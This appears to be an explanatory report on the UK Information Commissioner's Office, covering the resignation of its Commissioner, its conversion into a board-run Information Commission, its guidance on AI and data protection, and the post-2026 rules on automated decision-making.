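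The ICO (2026) went further than it had on 10 June, saying the investigation had made clear that Edwards's behaviour "fell short of the conduct expected from a public official". Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State at DSIT, criticised him more strongly in a letter to the committee the same day. She wrote that the investigation had upheld multiple allegations, that several women had told the investigator they felt offended, shocked and uncomfortable after dealing with him, and that she had seen evidence of "vulgar and highly sexualised language". She objected to his description of these incidents as misplaced humour, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Secretary of State, re* (2026). After she made similar remarks on LinkedIn, the ICO added to its statement that his actions were "completely at odds with our values" and that it did not accept sexual harassment, bullying or discrimination.

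On 8 July Kendall told the committee that the investigator had found "sexual harassment and bullying". She also said that Edwards was preparing to serve legal papers on one of the women who had raised concerns about him (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). Edwards had not commented publicly on the findings in that detail, and had not replied when *Computer Weekly* asked him to respond to Kendall's earlier post.

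Neither the ICO nor the government has published the investigator's report, so the public does not know how many complaints there were, what each one alleged, which of them the investigator upheld or what Edwards said in his defence. Outsiders have to rely on his short statement and on summaries by the ICO and Kendall, who had both read the findings. His objection to how the investigation was conducted is also hard to assess, because he did not say publicly what was wrong with it. His resignation ended the process before DSIT had announced a decision.

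Jon Baines (2026), a data protection specialist at the law firm Mishcon de Reya, called the resignation unprecedented because every previous Commissioner or Registrar since 1984 had served a full term. MPs were also concerned about the staff who remained. At the July hearing, committee member Maya Ellis cited a letter in which the PCS union told Kendall that the problems extended beyond Edwards to other managers. Kendall promised an independent review of the ICO's culture, accountability and governance, which began in November.

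### How Paul Arnold held the Commissioner's powers

The ICO was still a corporation sole, a legal person consisting of one office-holder, so Edwards's absence raised the question of who could lawfully use its powers. Until 10 June, ICO staff took most decisions under a scheme of delegation, a document in which the Commissioner authorises others to act for him. Edwards had last approved the scheme in July 2025. A few responsibilities belonged to the Commissioner alone, and Edwards remained available for those from 26 February, although he was under investigation and had agreed to avoid nearly all contact with his staff.

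On 10 June the ICO declared Edwards temporarily unable to act. Under Schedule 12 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the deputy commissioners take over the reserved responsibilities when a Commissioner cannot act or the post is vacant. The scheme of delegation assigned them to Arnold, who was both a deputy commissioner and chief executive. When Edwards resigned nine days later, the legal reason changed from incapacity to vacancy, but Arnold kept the same powers. IDM reported that Arnold had carried out the statutory responsibilities throughout, but according to the ICO's chronology he took over the reserved ones only in June.

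Arnold needed a separate appointment to answer to Parliament for the ICO's spending, so DSIT made him temporary accounting officer on 8 June. As a result, he replaced Edwards as signatory of the ICO's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) and as author of its foreword. Edwards had also been due to chair the Information Commission, so his resignation left the new body without a chair before it had begun work.

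## Who runs the regulator now that it is the Information Commission?

Paul Arnold held the Commissioner's powers from June to September 2026. On 30 September they passed to the Information Commission, a body corporate (a legal person separate from the people who run it). Its members make decisions collectively. The eight-member board consists of Arnold, who is interim chief executive, and seven non-executives whom ministers appointed in July. One of the seven, Maggie Carver, is acting chair until the government finds a permanent one.

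### How the powers moved

The government made the change in two stages. On 20 August 2025 it brought section 117 of the 2025 Act into force, which created the Commission but gave it no powers. The Information Commissioner kept them for the next 13 months, while Edwards served as both Commissioner and chair of the Commission. In Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026), the record of a House of Lords debate on 17 March 2026, the government whip Lord Leong said that Edwards had become the Commission's first chair on the day it was created. On 30 September 2026 the government abolished the office of Commissioner and transferred its functions to the Commission.

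That second stage came late. On 25 February 2026 Edwards told a conference in London that it was a few weeks away, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Data Watchdog Gets a Makeover to Match Growing Demands*. He stepped back from his duties the next day. In the March debate Leong gave no date more precise than "later in spring" and told peers that the current Commissioner would chair the new body. He did not mention Edwards's absence, although DSIT knew about it. Lord Clement-Jones, speaking for the Liberal Democrats, objected that any private business would have a target date. Leong replied that the government had to finish appointing the board first, which it did only in July.

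Cases in progress continued under the new Commission. Under section 119 of the 2025 Act, a reference to the Information Commissioner in any law or document now means the Information Commission. The Metropolitan Police, for example, must send the Commission the progress reports that the ICO demanded in September. The Act also allows the Secretary of State to transfer property, staff contracts and litigation, so a company cannot escape a lawsuit on the grounds that its original opponent no longer exists.

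According to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet*, the chair will keep the old title of "Information Commissioner". The next Information Commissioner will have to persuade colleagues, because the powers belong to the Commission as a whole.

### Appointment and removal

The King appoints the chair on the Secretary of State's recommendation, for a single term of no more than seven years. As with the old Commissioner, only the King can remove the chair, and only after both Houses of Parliament ask him to. The Secretary of State appoints the other non-executives after consulting the chair, and can remove them on limited grounds such as serious misconduct. The non-executives appoint the chief executive and any other executive members, who are employees of the Commission.

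According to the Act's explanatory notes, ministers must select the chair and the other members on merit, after fair and open competition. The Commission must have between three and 14 members, and the non-executives must outnumber the executives as far as practicable. But the Secretary of State can change the upper limit by regulations and direct how many executives the board may have.

These rules would have made only a limited difference in the Edwards affair. The Commission cannot dismiss a chair for misconduct, just as the ICO could not dismiss Edwards. But the other members can go on taking decisions while the chair is away, so a board with a deputy chair should not need the declaration of incapacity that the ICO made in June.

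### The board and the executives

Markson (2026), in *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs*, describes the careers of the non-executives:

| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Maggie Carver | Deputy chair of Ofcom until 2024; has chaired the news company ITN and the British Board of Film Classification |
| Gary Kildare | Former member of IBM's global leadership team |
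| Hilary Newiss | Former intellectual property partner in a law firm; board roles in science, health and innovation |
| Scott McPherson | Former senior civil servant who led large programmes in health, justice and policing |
| Laurie Benson | Former media executive at Bloomberg Media, CNN and *Time* |
| Sukhvinder Kaur-Stubbs | Board member of the Regulator of Social Housing |
| Stephen Cohen | More than 45 years in asset management and corporate governance |

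Each of them receives £25,000 a year for an initial term of three years. Carver and Kildare have the most obvious experience of technology, Carver from regulating communications companies and Kildare from working at one of the oldest computer companies. McPherson's experience is also relevant because public bodies in health, justice and policing are among the ICO's main concerns about AI. Markson's descriptions of the seven careers don't mention building or studying AI systems.

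Privacy Laws & Business' *IC Board members named as part of broader data policy planning* points out a more basic gap, which is that the new members' experience does not include data protection law. How much this matters depends on what the board does. Infosecurity Magazine reports that its members will share responsibility for strategy and choose which decisions to leave to the executives. A board that decides only on strategy can manage without specialists, but this one would probably want to decide on a fine against a large AI developer, and its members would then depend on their staff to explain the law.

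Arnold has worked at the ICO for nearly three decades and is the only executive on the board. He became the Commission's first chief executive in the summer of 2025 for a two-year term. He was in post before the non-executives, who will need to reappoint or replace him in 2027. William Malcolm, the Executive Director for Regulatory Risk and Innovation, runs the part of the office closest to new technology but does not sit on the board. The ICO published his advice to developers of AI agents in November 2026.

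According to the ICO, one of the board's first acts was to choose Carver as deputy chair, and she also took on the chair's duties. DSIT had begun recruiting a permanent chair in July, and the ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026) gives 19 August as the closing date for applications. DCMS took over the recruitment and expects to finish in spring 2027. Carver was still acting chair on 26 November.

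The 2025 Act requires the regulator to publish a strategy for its data protection work within 18 months of 20 August 2025, so by 19 February 2027. Unless DCMS appoints a permanent chair sooner than planned, the strategy will be written before the chair arrives. The ICO has named AI as one of the priorities in its forthcoming corporate strategy, along with cyber resilience, children's privacy and public services.

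### The statutory duties

The board must pursue the principal objective set by section 91 of the 2025 Act, which has applied since August 2025 and so bound Edwards and Arnold before it bound the board. The objective combines a duty to protect personal data, which restates an older duty, with a new duty to promote public trust. The regulator must weigh the interests of the people concerned, controllers and the wider public when deciding what level of protection is appropriate.

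The regulator must consider the other matters in section 91 (innovation, competition, crime, security and children) only where it thinks they are relevant. The government wrote in its factsheet that these duties "sit below" the principal objective. A public body that must "have regard" to something must consider it seriously, but may decide that something else matters more.

The duties affect which cases the ICO opens and which powers it uses, but they do not change the test for whether a company has broken the law. A developer still needs a lawful basis, however innovative its product is. Suppose a start-up sells a homework tutor built on a chatbot, keeps its pupils' conversations and trains its next model on them without telling anyone. The start-up could appeal to innovation, because the tutor is useful, and to competition, because a heavy fine might leave the market to larger firms. But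 the duty concerning children counts against it, since a twelve-year-old is unlikely to realise that the company will reuse what she types. The ICO could take account of these duties by ordering the firm to delete the stored conversations and stop training on them, while leaving the tutor in use.

The crime duty would support a bank that trains a model to detect fraud, although the bank would still have to show that it needed all the data it used. Enforcement can also help competition, for example when the ICO acts against a large developer that ignores the law while a smaller rival spends money on obeying it.

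Companies and campaigners could also cite the duties in legal challenges. A company could tell the tribunal that the ICO gave too little thought to innovation when it issued an order. A campaign group could ask the High Court to find that the ICO had let innovation override protection. The ranking in the factsheet might help the campaigners, though a judge would interpret the Act, not the government's summary of it.

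Arnold denies that the aims conflict. *UK Information Commission takes shape with non-executive board appointments*, by LaCasse, quotes a post in which he wrote that "this is not a trade-off" and that protection, innovation and growth should be inseparable. Edwards had similarly argued that people who distrust AI will use it less. This is plausible over many years and across a whole economy, but less convincing in a single case, where the ICO may have to tell a company to delete data that it spent a great deal of money collecting.

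Parliament attached several reporting duties to the new objective. Each year the regulator must tell Parliament what it has done to fulfil its duties, publish an analysis of its performance against key indicators, and report on its regulatory action, including the nature of its investigations, how long they took and which powers it used. These reports could make arguments about its record on AI easier to settle if it counts AI cases separately, which the Act does not require.

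### The argument over independence

Arnold argued for a board at the February conference, the day before Edwards stepped back. He called giving one person all the agency's responsibilities "almost preposterous", given how large the ICO had become. He also argued that a board would bring a wider range of views and more continuity. Under the old system, a new Commissioner arrived about every five years with a different personal vision, which made it hard for businesses to plan. He admitted that a single Commissioner could open investigations quickly, but thought the board could keep this speed by delegating.

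Events soon supported him on resilience, because for several months Edwards still held the powers he had not delegated, even though he had agreed to stay away. The evidence for continuity is weaker. Arnold said that members' terms would be staggered so that the board changed gradually, but the government appointed all seven non-executives for three years from the same day. Unless it extends some of these terms or ends others early, all seven will finish in September 2029.

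The government also argues that boards are normal for regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority and Ofcom all have one. Ministers choose the leaders of those bodies too. In DSIT's *Government announces preferred candidate for Ofcom Chair*, Liz Kendall named the business leader Sir Ian Cheshire as her choice, subject to a hearing before a committee of MPs.

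In the March debate, Clement-Jones accepted the regulations, which only changed the regulator's name in other laws, but called the reform itself a threat to the regulator's independence. He argued that the Secretary of State would appoint most of the members and so would have more chance to interfere and more influence over the Commission's priorities. He said the Act had "traded independence for bureaucratic convenience". Leong answered that sharing the powers across a board would protect independence, because one person would no longer hold them.

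Both have a point. Ministers also chose the old Commissioner, and a minister who wanted to stop an investigation would now have to win over several people instead of one. But a Commissioner could serve only one term and had no reason to please ministers in the hope of another. The non-executives have three-year terms that the government describes as initial, and any who want to stay will need a minister's approval. They are paid £25,000 a year, so few are likely to depend on it for a living, which reduces the risk somewhat.

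The text of section 91 gives less support to Clement-Jones's point about priorities, because the regulator writes its own strategy and doesn't need a minister to approve it. Ministers have more direct influence through codes of practice. They can require the regulator to write a code on a subject of their choice, as they have done with AI, and the regulator must consult them before drafting it. They can also change the law. In July 2026 DSIT asked organisations for examples of AI projects they had abandoned for fear of breaking data protection rules.

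Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, supported the board but doubted it would be enough. He asked how the government would make sure the Commission could balance people's privacy against innovation and growth, and Leong said he would have to reply later. Critics who think the growth duties will weaken enforcement would ask much the same question, and changing who makes the decisions does not settle it.

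The European Union also has an interest in the Information Commission's independence. Under the GDPR, companies can send personal data freely from the EU to a country that the European Commission judges to have "adequate" protection, and one condition is an independent and effective regulator. The European Commission renewed its decision for the UK in December 2025, after the 2025 Act became law, so the reform did not by itself end the UK's adequacy status. But the European Commission could judge only the design of the new body, because the board did not yet exist. If ministers were later seen to interfere with the board, the UK could lose that status, which would hurt British companies that handle European data.

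### A new department and the Monaghan review

The regulator changed sponsoring department as well as legal form. The sponsor handles its appointments and answers for it in Parliament. DSIT still had this role in mid-July 2026, when Kendall announced the non-executives. By 30 September, a wider reorganisation of government had moved it to DCMS, under Lisa Nandy. The move did not clearly separate the regulator from the ministers responsible for promoting technology, because DCMS also gained a minister for digital government, Stephanie Peacock, whom it quoted in its announcement of the new Commission.

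Nandy also took over the independent review that Kendall had promised in July. According to DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched*, it began on 26 November under Karon Monaghan KC, a barrister specialising in equality, employment, public and human rights law. While the investigation into Edwards dealt with his conduct, Monaghan will examine the organisation's culture and norms of behaviour, how it receives and acts on concerns, its leadership and governance, and its relationship with DCMS.

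The Commission's board and DCMS agreed the terms of reference after consulting the ICO's trade unions, according to the ICO. Monaghan will gather the evidence and reach her own conclusions, but the board and DCMS helped set the limits of her work, which includes examining their relationship. Current and former staff can choose whether to contribute, and some may hesitate given Edwards's reported plans for legal action against a woman who had raised concerns.

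The review covers the regulator's treatment of staff and its governance, so it is unlikely to cover in much detail whether the ICO enforces the law firmly enough against AI companies. It could still affect enforcement if Monaghan finds that staff were reluctant to challenge senior managers, because a regulator needs people who will tell their superiors that a case is weak or that a company deserves a harsher penalty. Carver has promised that the ICO will follow all of Monaghan's recommendations, though he has not yet seen any of them. DCMS expects the report in the first quarter of 2027 and says it will publish the findings. The new chair, due that spring, would then be responsible for carrying out the recommendations.

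## What does the ICO expect of an organisation that builds or uses AI?

The ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) contains most of its advice on AI. Reuben Binns and his colleagues finished the first version in July 2020. It was 80 pages long, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection*. The ICO expanded it to more than 130 pages in March 2023 after businesses asked for clearer advice on fairness. The guidance is for anyone who processes personal data with AI, from a developer training a model to a council buying a chatbot. Data protection law does not use the term "AI", so a bank's old credit-scoring formula raises many of the same questions as a neural network.

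The guidance is not binding law. The ICO's *About this guidance* explains that "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks good practice. An organisation can ignore the good practice without penalty if it complies with the law another way. But the ICO's auditors and investigators use the same guidance, so an organisation that departs from it should be ready to explain why. Inside Global Tech's *UK ICO Updates Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2023) describes the guidance as a useful sign for lawyers of how the ICO might apply the UK GDPR. Since the 2025 Act, the ICO has marked several chapters as under review.

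### The impact assessment

An insurer that wants a model to pick out claims likely to be fraudulent should begin its data protection impact assessment before it builds or buys anything. The ICO says in *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* that the "vast majority" of AI uses are risky enough to require one. Three kinds of processing always require one: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them, large-scale use of special category data, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

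Some organisations complained that the ICO's 2020 draft misread the law by treating an assessment as compulsory whenever AI processes personal data (ICO, 2020). The current text acknowledges that some uses of AI are not high-risk, but an organisation that decides its own use is not high-risk must document how it reached that decision.

The insurer would have to describe what data the model uses, where it comes from, how many customers it concerns and whether those customers would expect this use. It would also have to record the model's margin of error, and whether a member of staff checks each flagged claim and can overrule the model. The ICO wants evidence that AI is a sensible way to solve a real problem, so the insurer should explain why random checks or a few simple rules would not be enough. It must ask customers or their representatives for their views unless it has a good reason not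 to, such as security.

The insurer then scores each risk by likelihood and severity. The ICO distinguishes *allocative* harms, in which people lose money or opportunities, from *representational* harms, in which a system demeans or stereotypes a group. A late payment to an honest customer is an allocative harm. The insurer lists its safeguards, then records the remaining risk to see whether it has to consult the ICO. It should review the assessment whenever the system or its customers change. The ICO also says that senior managers cannot leave all of this work to their data scientists.

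### Controllers, processors and suppliers

If the insurer buys its model from a software company, the two need to know who is the controller for each step. The contract does not settle this, because the controller is whoever actually makes the main decisions about the data. A processor can still make technical choices, such as how to store the data or which programming language to use. The ICO works through three arrangements:

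- The supplier rents out computing power and standard tools, and the insurer builds its own model. The insurer is the controller and the supplier is probably a processor.
- The supplier trains a model and lets clients send it queries. The supplier is probably the controller for the training, and the insurer for the queries about its own claims.
- The supplier keeps a separate model for each client. The insurer is the sole controller if the separation is complete and an auditor can verify it.

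Many real arrangements fall between these. The ICO lists choices that might turn a supplier into a controller, including the source of the training data and the balance between missed frauds and false alarms, but leaves the answers to later guidance. Respondents in 2020 had already complained that the ICO treated some typical processor activities as controller activities. The page still includes a promise to revisit the subject in a review planned for 2021.

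An organisation that buys an AI system must state its data protection requirements when it procures the system, and should test the supplier's claims itself. The ICO suggests asking which demographic groups the developer trained the model on, what bias it has found and what fairness tests it has run. A buyer that cannot tell whether a product complies should choose another. A large insurer can make these checks, but a small charity may lack the expertise and bargaining power. The ICO now plans separate advice on buying AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*.

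### A lawful basis for each stage

The insurer uses personal data first to train the model and then to assess new claims. The ICO's *How do we ensure lawfulness in AI?* treats these as separate purposes, each of which needs a lawful basis. A contract might justify using a customer's data to settle her claim, but it would rarely justify using that data for training, because the model would work almost as well without it. Consent is a poor basis for training if people cannot understand all the ways a developer might use their data, and they must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. A hospital could rely on vital interests to run a diagnostic model on an unconscious patient's scan, but probably not to develop the model.

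The insurer would therefore probably rely on legitimate interests for both stages. It would have to justify using each type of data, and the ICO does not accept "the mere possibility that some data might be useful" as a justification. It should choose its lawful basis before it starts, because it cannot change it later without good reason.

A model may also infer special category data. If the insurer sets out to infer from a customer's purchases that she is ill, it needs an Article 9 condition. In October 2024 the ICO changed its explanation of this rule. It now considers whether an organisation intends to draw the inference or treat someone differently because of it, not how certain the inference is.

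### Two meanings of accuracy

Under the UK GDPR's accuracy principle, a controller must take all reasonable steps to ensure that personal data is not incorrect or misleading about any matter of fact, and must correct or delete any that is. Engineers use "accuracy" to mean how often a model's answers match the right answers in test data. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) calls this *statistical accuracy* to distinguish it from the legal principle.

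An insurer whose fraud model is right about 98% of customers still holds inaccurate data in law if it writes "committed fraud" on an honest customer's file. An entry saying "the model rated this claim high-risk on 3 March" would be true even though the customer is honest. The ICO therefore tells organisations to label predictions as predictions, record which system and data produced them, and add a note if the system turns out to have been faulty. The customer can ask the insurer to put her own evidence on the file.

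A label does not excuse a bad model, because an organisation that acts on poor predictions may breach the fairness principle. In 2024 the law firm Cripps raised a related worry about generative AI. It agreed that developers should be open about inaccuracy, but feared that some would release models with lengthy disclaimers and make little effort to improve them. It asked how the ICO would prevent this. The guidance partly answers the question by requiring a system to be statistically accurate enough for its purpose, but it gives no figure for this.

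### A worked example

Suppose the insurer tests its model on 10,000 old claims, of which investigators found 200 to be fraudulent. These figures are invented. The results form a *confusion matrix*, a table that compares the model's answers with the truth:

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 (true positives) | 150 (false positives) | 300 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 9,650 (true negatives) | 9,700 |
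| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 9,800 of the 10,000 claims, so its overall statistical accuracy is 98%. But a program that never flagged anything would also be right about 9,800 claims, and it would catch no fraud. The ICO therefore prefers measures that separate the two kinds of error.

*Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. Here it is 150 ÷ 300, or 50%, so half the people the model flags are honest. *Recall* is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, which is 150 ÷ 200, or 75%.

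The insurer can usually raise precision by accepting lower recall, or the reverse. The model scores each claim, and the insurer flags claims that score above a threshold it chooses. Suppose a higher threshold produces 140 flags, 120 of them correct. Precision rises to 86% (120 ÷ 140) and recall falls to 60% (120 ÷ 200). The insurer now flags 20 honest customers instead of 150, but misses 80 frauds instead of 50.

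The ICO tells organisations to give priority to avoiding the more harmful error, but does not say which threshold to choose. If a flag only means that a claims handler reads the file again, the insurer could defend the lower threshold. If a flag delays payment for months to someone whose house has burned down, wrongly flagging 150 customers would be hard to justify. The insurer should record its choice and reasons in the impact assessment.

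It should also ask how far to trust the table. If the investigators missed some frauds in the old claims, the table counts those frauds as genuine claims, and its figures for precision and recall may be wrong. The ICO's *Statistical accuracy*, part of its audit toolkit, warns that results from wrongly labelled data are unreliable. Performance also changes after launch, because fraudsters adapt to the model. The ICO calls this *drift*. It expects organisations to monitor their systems, more often where errors do more harm, and to decide in advance how far performance can fall before they retrain.

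### Fairness and discrimination

Processing is fair if people would reasonably expect it and it does not harm them without justification. The ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023) states that AI processing which leads to unjust discrimination breaks this principle. The insurer therefore needs to know who its 150 false positives are. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,800 genuine claims came from people who had recently moved to Britain, and 60 of the false positives were among them. The model would have wrongly flagged 6% of the newcomers but only about 1% of everyone else (90 of 8,800), a difference that the overall figures do not show.

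The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* describes how this can happen, using the example of a bank whose model gives women lower credit scores. The bank may have had few female borrowers, so the model mostly learned men's repayment patterns. Or its staff may have refused women loans out of prejudice in the past, and the model learned to copy them. In the insurer's case, investigators may have examined newcomers' claims more closely and so found more of their frauds.

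Deleting the sensitive column from the data may not help, because other details can stand in for it. In the ICO's example, an employer that uses a model to recommend redundancies removes workers' sex from the data but leaves in their working hours. If more women work part-time, the model can still discriminate against them. A short credit history could identify the insurer's newcomers in the same way.

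The insurer might add more data about newcomers, change how the model learns or adjust its results afterwards. It can check the effect with mathematical measures of fairness, but the ICO warns that some of them conflict. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 genuine claims, and one also makes 100 fraudulent claims while the other makes 20. A model catches 75% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine claims in both groups, so its error rates are equal. But a flag is right 60% of the time in the first group (75 of 125 flags) and only 23% of the time in the second (15 of 65). To equalise those percentages, the insurer would have to accept different error rates for the two groups. The ICO leaves the organisation to choose between the measures according to its context, and regards them as only one part of an assessment of fairness.

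Testing for bias may require sensitive data that an organisation would rather not hold. An employer needs to know some applicants' religion to find out whether its CV-scoring tool marks down Muslims or Catholics. The ICO accepts that an employer may collect this from a sample of applicants under a condition in the 2018 Act about equality of opportunity. No Article 9 condition is specifically for bias testing, so each organisation must find one that fits. An organisation can also comply with data protection law and still breach the Equality Act 2010, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission oversees.

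### Data minimisation and security

Engineers often improve a model by giving it more data, but the data minimisation principle limits them to data that is adequate, relevant and necessary. The law firm Slaughter and May (2023) noted that the principle looks particularly problematic for AI at first glance. The ICO says an organisation may use large amounts of personal data if it can explain why it needs them, but may not keep data just because they might become useful. If the insurer's model has the same precision and recall without customers' occupations, the insurer should leave them out.

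Data minimisation also limits the damage when data leaks, and AI systems can leak it in unfamiliar ways. An attacker may learn about the people in a training set by querying the trained model, without access to the data itself.

In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person was in the training data. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. The attacker enters the person's details and compares the model's confidence in its answer with its usual confidence on cases it was not trained on. An unusually confident answer suggests that the person was in the training data. If a clinic trained the model only on patients with HIV, the attacker can then infer the person's diagnosis.

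In *model inversion*, the attacker tries to recover personal details. Suppose a model recommends a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and a genetic marker, and the attacker knows all of these except the marker. He tries each possible marker until the model recommends the dose the patient takes. With a facial recognition model, an attacker can start from a blank image and alter it step by step to raise the model's confidence that it shows a named person. The result may resemble that person's face. Language models can leak more directly, by repeating passages of their training text.

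Because of these attacks, the ICO tells organisations that a trained model may itself contain personal data. In October 2026 the ICO took a more detailed position on foundation models.

Developers can reduce the risk by preventing a model from fitting its training examples too closely, hiding its confidence scores from users, and watching for suspicious query patterns. They can also use *differential privacy*, which adds carefully measured random noise so that no single person's data has much effect on the result. The ICO recommends combining such methods with human judgement. Differential privacy can limit the chance that someone picks a person out of a dataset, but it does not measure how much harm that would cause.

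### Individual rights

People keep their data protection rights at every stage, so the insurer must be able to find a customer's data in the training set, in her claim file and in the model's predictions. If she makes an access request, the insurer must normally disclose her fraud score, although it can withhold information if releasing it would hinder the detection of crime. An error in her live file matters more than one in the training data, because it can delay her payment, while a single training record hardly affects the model. The ICO warns that the quantity of data in AI systems may overwhelm an organisation's existing procedures for correcting and deleting it.

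Data rights are harder to honour when the model itself contains personal data. If a customer successfully asks for her data to be erased, the insurer might have to retrain the model. The insurer should therefore test a model for leaks of personal data before release, when changes are cheaper. The customer may also want to contest the decision on her claim, and the law gives her stronger rights if that decision was fully automated.

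### Explaining decisions

The customer cannot contest a decision that she does not understand. In *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute distinguish six types of explanation, shown here for the insurer's customer:

| Type | What it covers | What the insurer might tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | The claim came ten days after the policy began |
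| Responsibility | Who runs the system and who can review a decision | How to reach the claims team |
| Data | What data the organisation used, and how | It used her past claims but not her social media |
| Fairness | How the organisation guards against bias | It compares false alarms across groups of customers |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | Half of flagged claims turn out to be genuine |
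| Impact | How the organisation has considered the system's effects on people | It makes emergency payments while it checks a claim |

An organisation can explain how it designed and ran the system properly, or why the system reached a particular result. The customer will usually want to know both. As the citizens' juries suggested, the order of priority depends on the setting, and the insurer's customer mainly needs the rationale and someone to contact.

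Explanations also carry risks. If the insurer publishes exactly what triggers a flag, fraudsters will avoid those triggers, and a very detailed explanation can help an attacker extract training data. The ICO lists security and commercial secrecy among the interests an organisation has to weigh against openness. The insurer could tell the customer why it flagged her claim without publishing the model's full list of signals.

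### The risk toolkit

The ICO turned much of this advice into the AI and data protection risk toolkit, a spreadsheet that organisations can use to check their own systems. It follows a system from design through training to use, and lists the risks to people at each stage with practical steps to reduce them. The user rates each risk, records what the organisation has done about it and rates the risk that remains.

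A separate toolkit, based on the ICO's audit framework, matches risks with controls. For example, the ICO's *Governance and accountability in AI* recommends regular audits and a checklist that developers can use to decide whether they need an impact assessment. Both toolkits help a firm that wants to comply, but they depend on its honesty. The ICO sees the insurer's ratings only if it asks for them.

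### Complaints about the guidance, and its replacement

Respondents also found the 2020 draft too technical. The ICO agreed that it could have marked the difficult passages more clearly, and it added a glossary and a note at the start of each part on who should read it. After businesses asked for clearer advice on fairness, the ICO published a longer text in 2023, but it still gave no figure for acceptable error or bias. No single number would suit both spam filters and cancer tests, but without one the insurer can follow every step and still not know whether the ICO would accept its threshold.

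The campaigners, academics and lawyers who wrote to MPs in 2025 were mainly concerned with enforcement. Their complaint also matters for the guidance, because a company has less reason to follow voluntary advice if it doubts that the regulator will act against companies that break the law.

Parts of the text are now out of date. In mid-2026, the fairness chapter still described the rules on automated decisions that the 2025 Act had replaced. *Our plans for new and updated guidance* explains that the ICO had to postpone or withdraw some other projects because of its work on the Act.

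The code of practice should give organisations firmer direction than the ICO's current guidance. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the regulations Ian Murray promised came into force on 12 May 2026 and require the Information Commission to write a code on AI and automated decision-making. The law firm advises any organisation that uses AI in decisions about people, even with bought-in tools, to list and assess those uses now. A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the ICO was still collecting evidence for the code in November. Until the ICO finishes the code, its 2023 guidance remains its fullest account of what the law requires of an AI system.

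## When may a machine make a decision about a person?

An insurer that lets its fraud model refuse claims on its own must follow extra rules that do not apply if staff decide each claim. These rules cover automated decision-making, in which a machine makes decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. Until February 2026 the UK GDPR banned most such decisions if they had serious effects. Since then it has allowed them if people can challenge the result, and a similar ban remains only for decisions that use special category data.

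### Which decisions the rules cover

The ICO's *What is ADM?* advises organisations to check whether a system makes a decision about a person, whether that decision is significant and whether it is solely automated. If all three are true, the rules apply, however simple the technology.

A decision is *significant* if it has a legal effect on the person or an effect of similar weight. Refusing a state benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan or a job usually has an effect of similar weight, while recommending a film does not. The ICO judges significance in context, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A week's delay to an insurance payment might be a nuisance to one customer but leave another unable to pay her rent.

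A decision is *solely automated* if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. The 2025 Act wrote this test into law, and organisations applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour). According to *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, the ICO's view is that someone must be able to influence the outcome before it takes effect, and must have the authority and competence to change it. A manager who approves 500 refusals with one click does not meet that standard, nor does a junior clerk who reads every file but is not allowed to overrule the software.

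The Act does not define the word "decision", and the ICO has given it a narrow meaning. Some employers begin with what recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and software rejects anyone who answers no. The ICO's *Key findings* on recruitment argues that this is not a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the applicant. On this view, employers need not offer a human review to people they could not lawfully hire. But the ICO applies the same reasoning to questions about skills that the employer has merely chosen to require. An applicant who misreads such a question is rejected just as surely as one with a low score, and on the ICO's reading the employer need not offer her the safeguards.

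### From a ban to safeguards

The table compares Article 22 of the UK GDPR with the four articles that replaced it. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* gives the text of the old article, and *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the 2025 Act sets out the new ones.

| | Article 22, until 4 February 2026 | Articles 22A to 22D, from 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A ban on solely automated significant decisions | Permission, with safeguards |
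| When an organisation may take one | If it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law requires or authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents | On any lawful basis except "recognised legitimate interests" |
| Extra conditions for special category data | One of those three exceptions, plus explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Explicit consent to the use of all the personal data behind the decision; or a contractual need or legal authority, plus a substantial public interest |
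| Main safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a right to contest | The same, plus information about the decisions taken |

The old article gave people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. Regulators read this as a ban that applied whether or not anyone objected. The ICO describes the new law as a "right of challenge with safeguards", which leaves more for the individual to do.

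The 2025 Act created a lawful basis called recognised legitimate interests for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. Bevan Brittan explains that an organisation relying on it does not have to carry out a balancing test. The Act does not let organisations rely on this basis for a decision that no human has checked.

The police have their own version of the rules, which covers only decisions with adverse effects. A force can withhold the safeguards when it needs to, for instance to avoid tipping off a suspect, but an officer must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The ICO can impose its largest fines on other organisations that breach the new restrictions or safeguards.

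The new law does not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Someone rejected by software in January 2026 can still rely on the old ban. Article 22 remains in force in the EU, so a British company that hires in Germany has to comply with both UK and EU rules.

### A CV-screening tool under both rules

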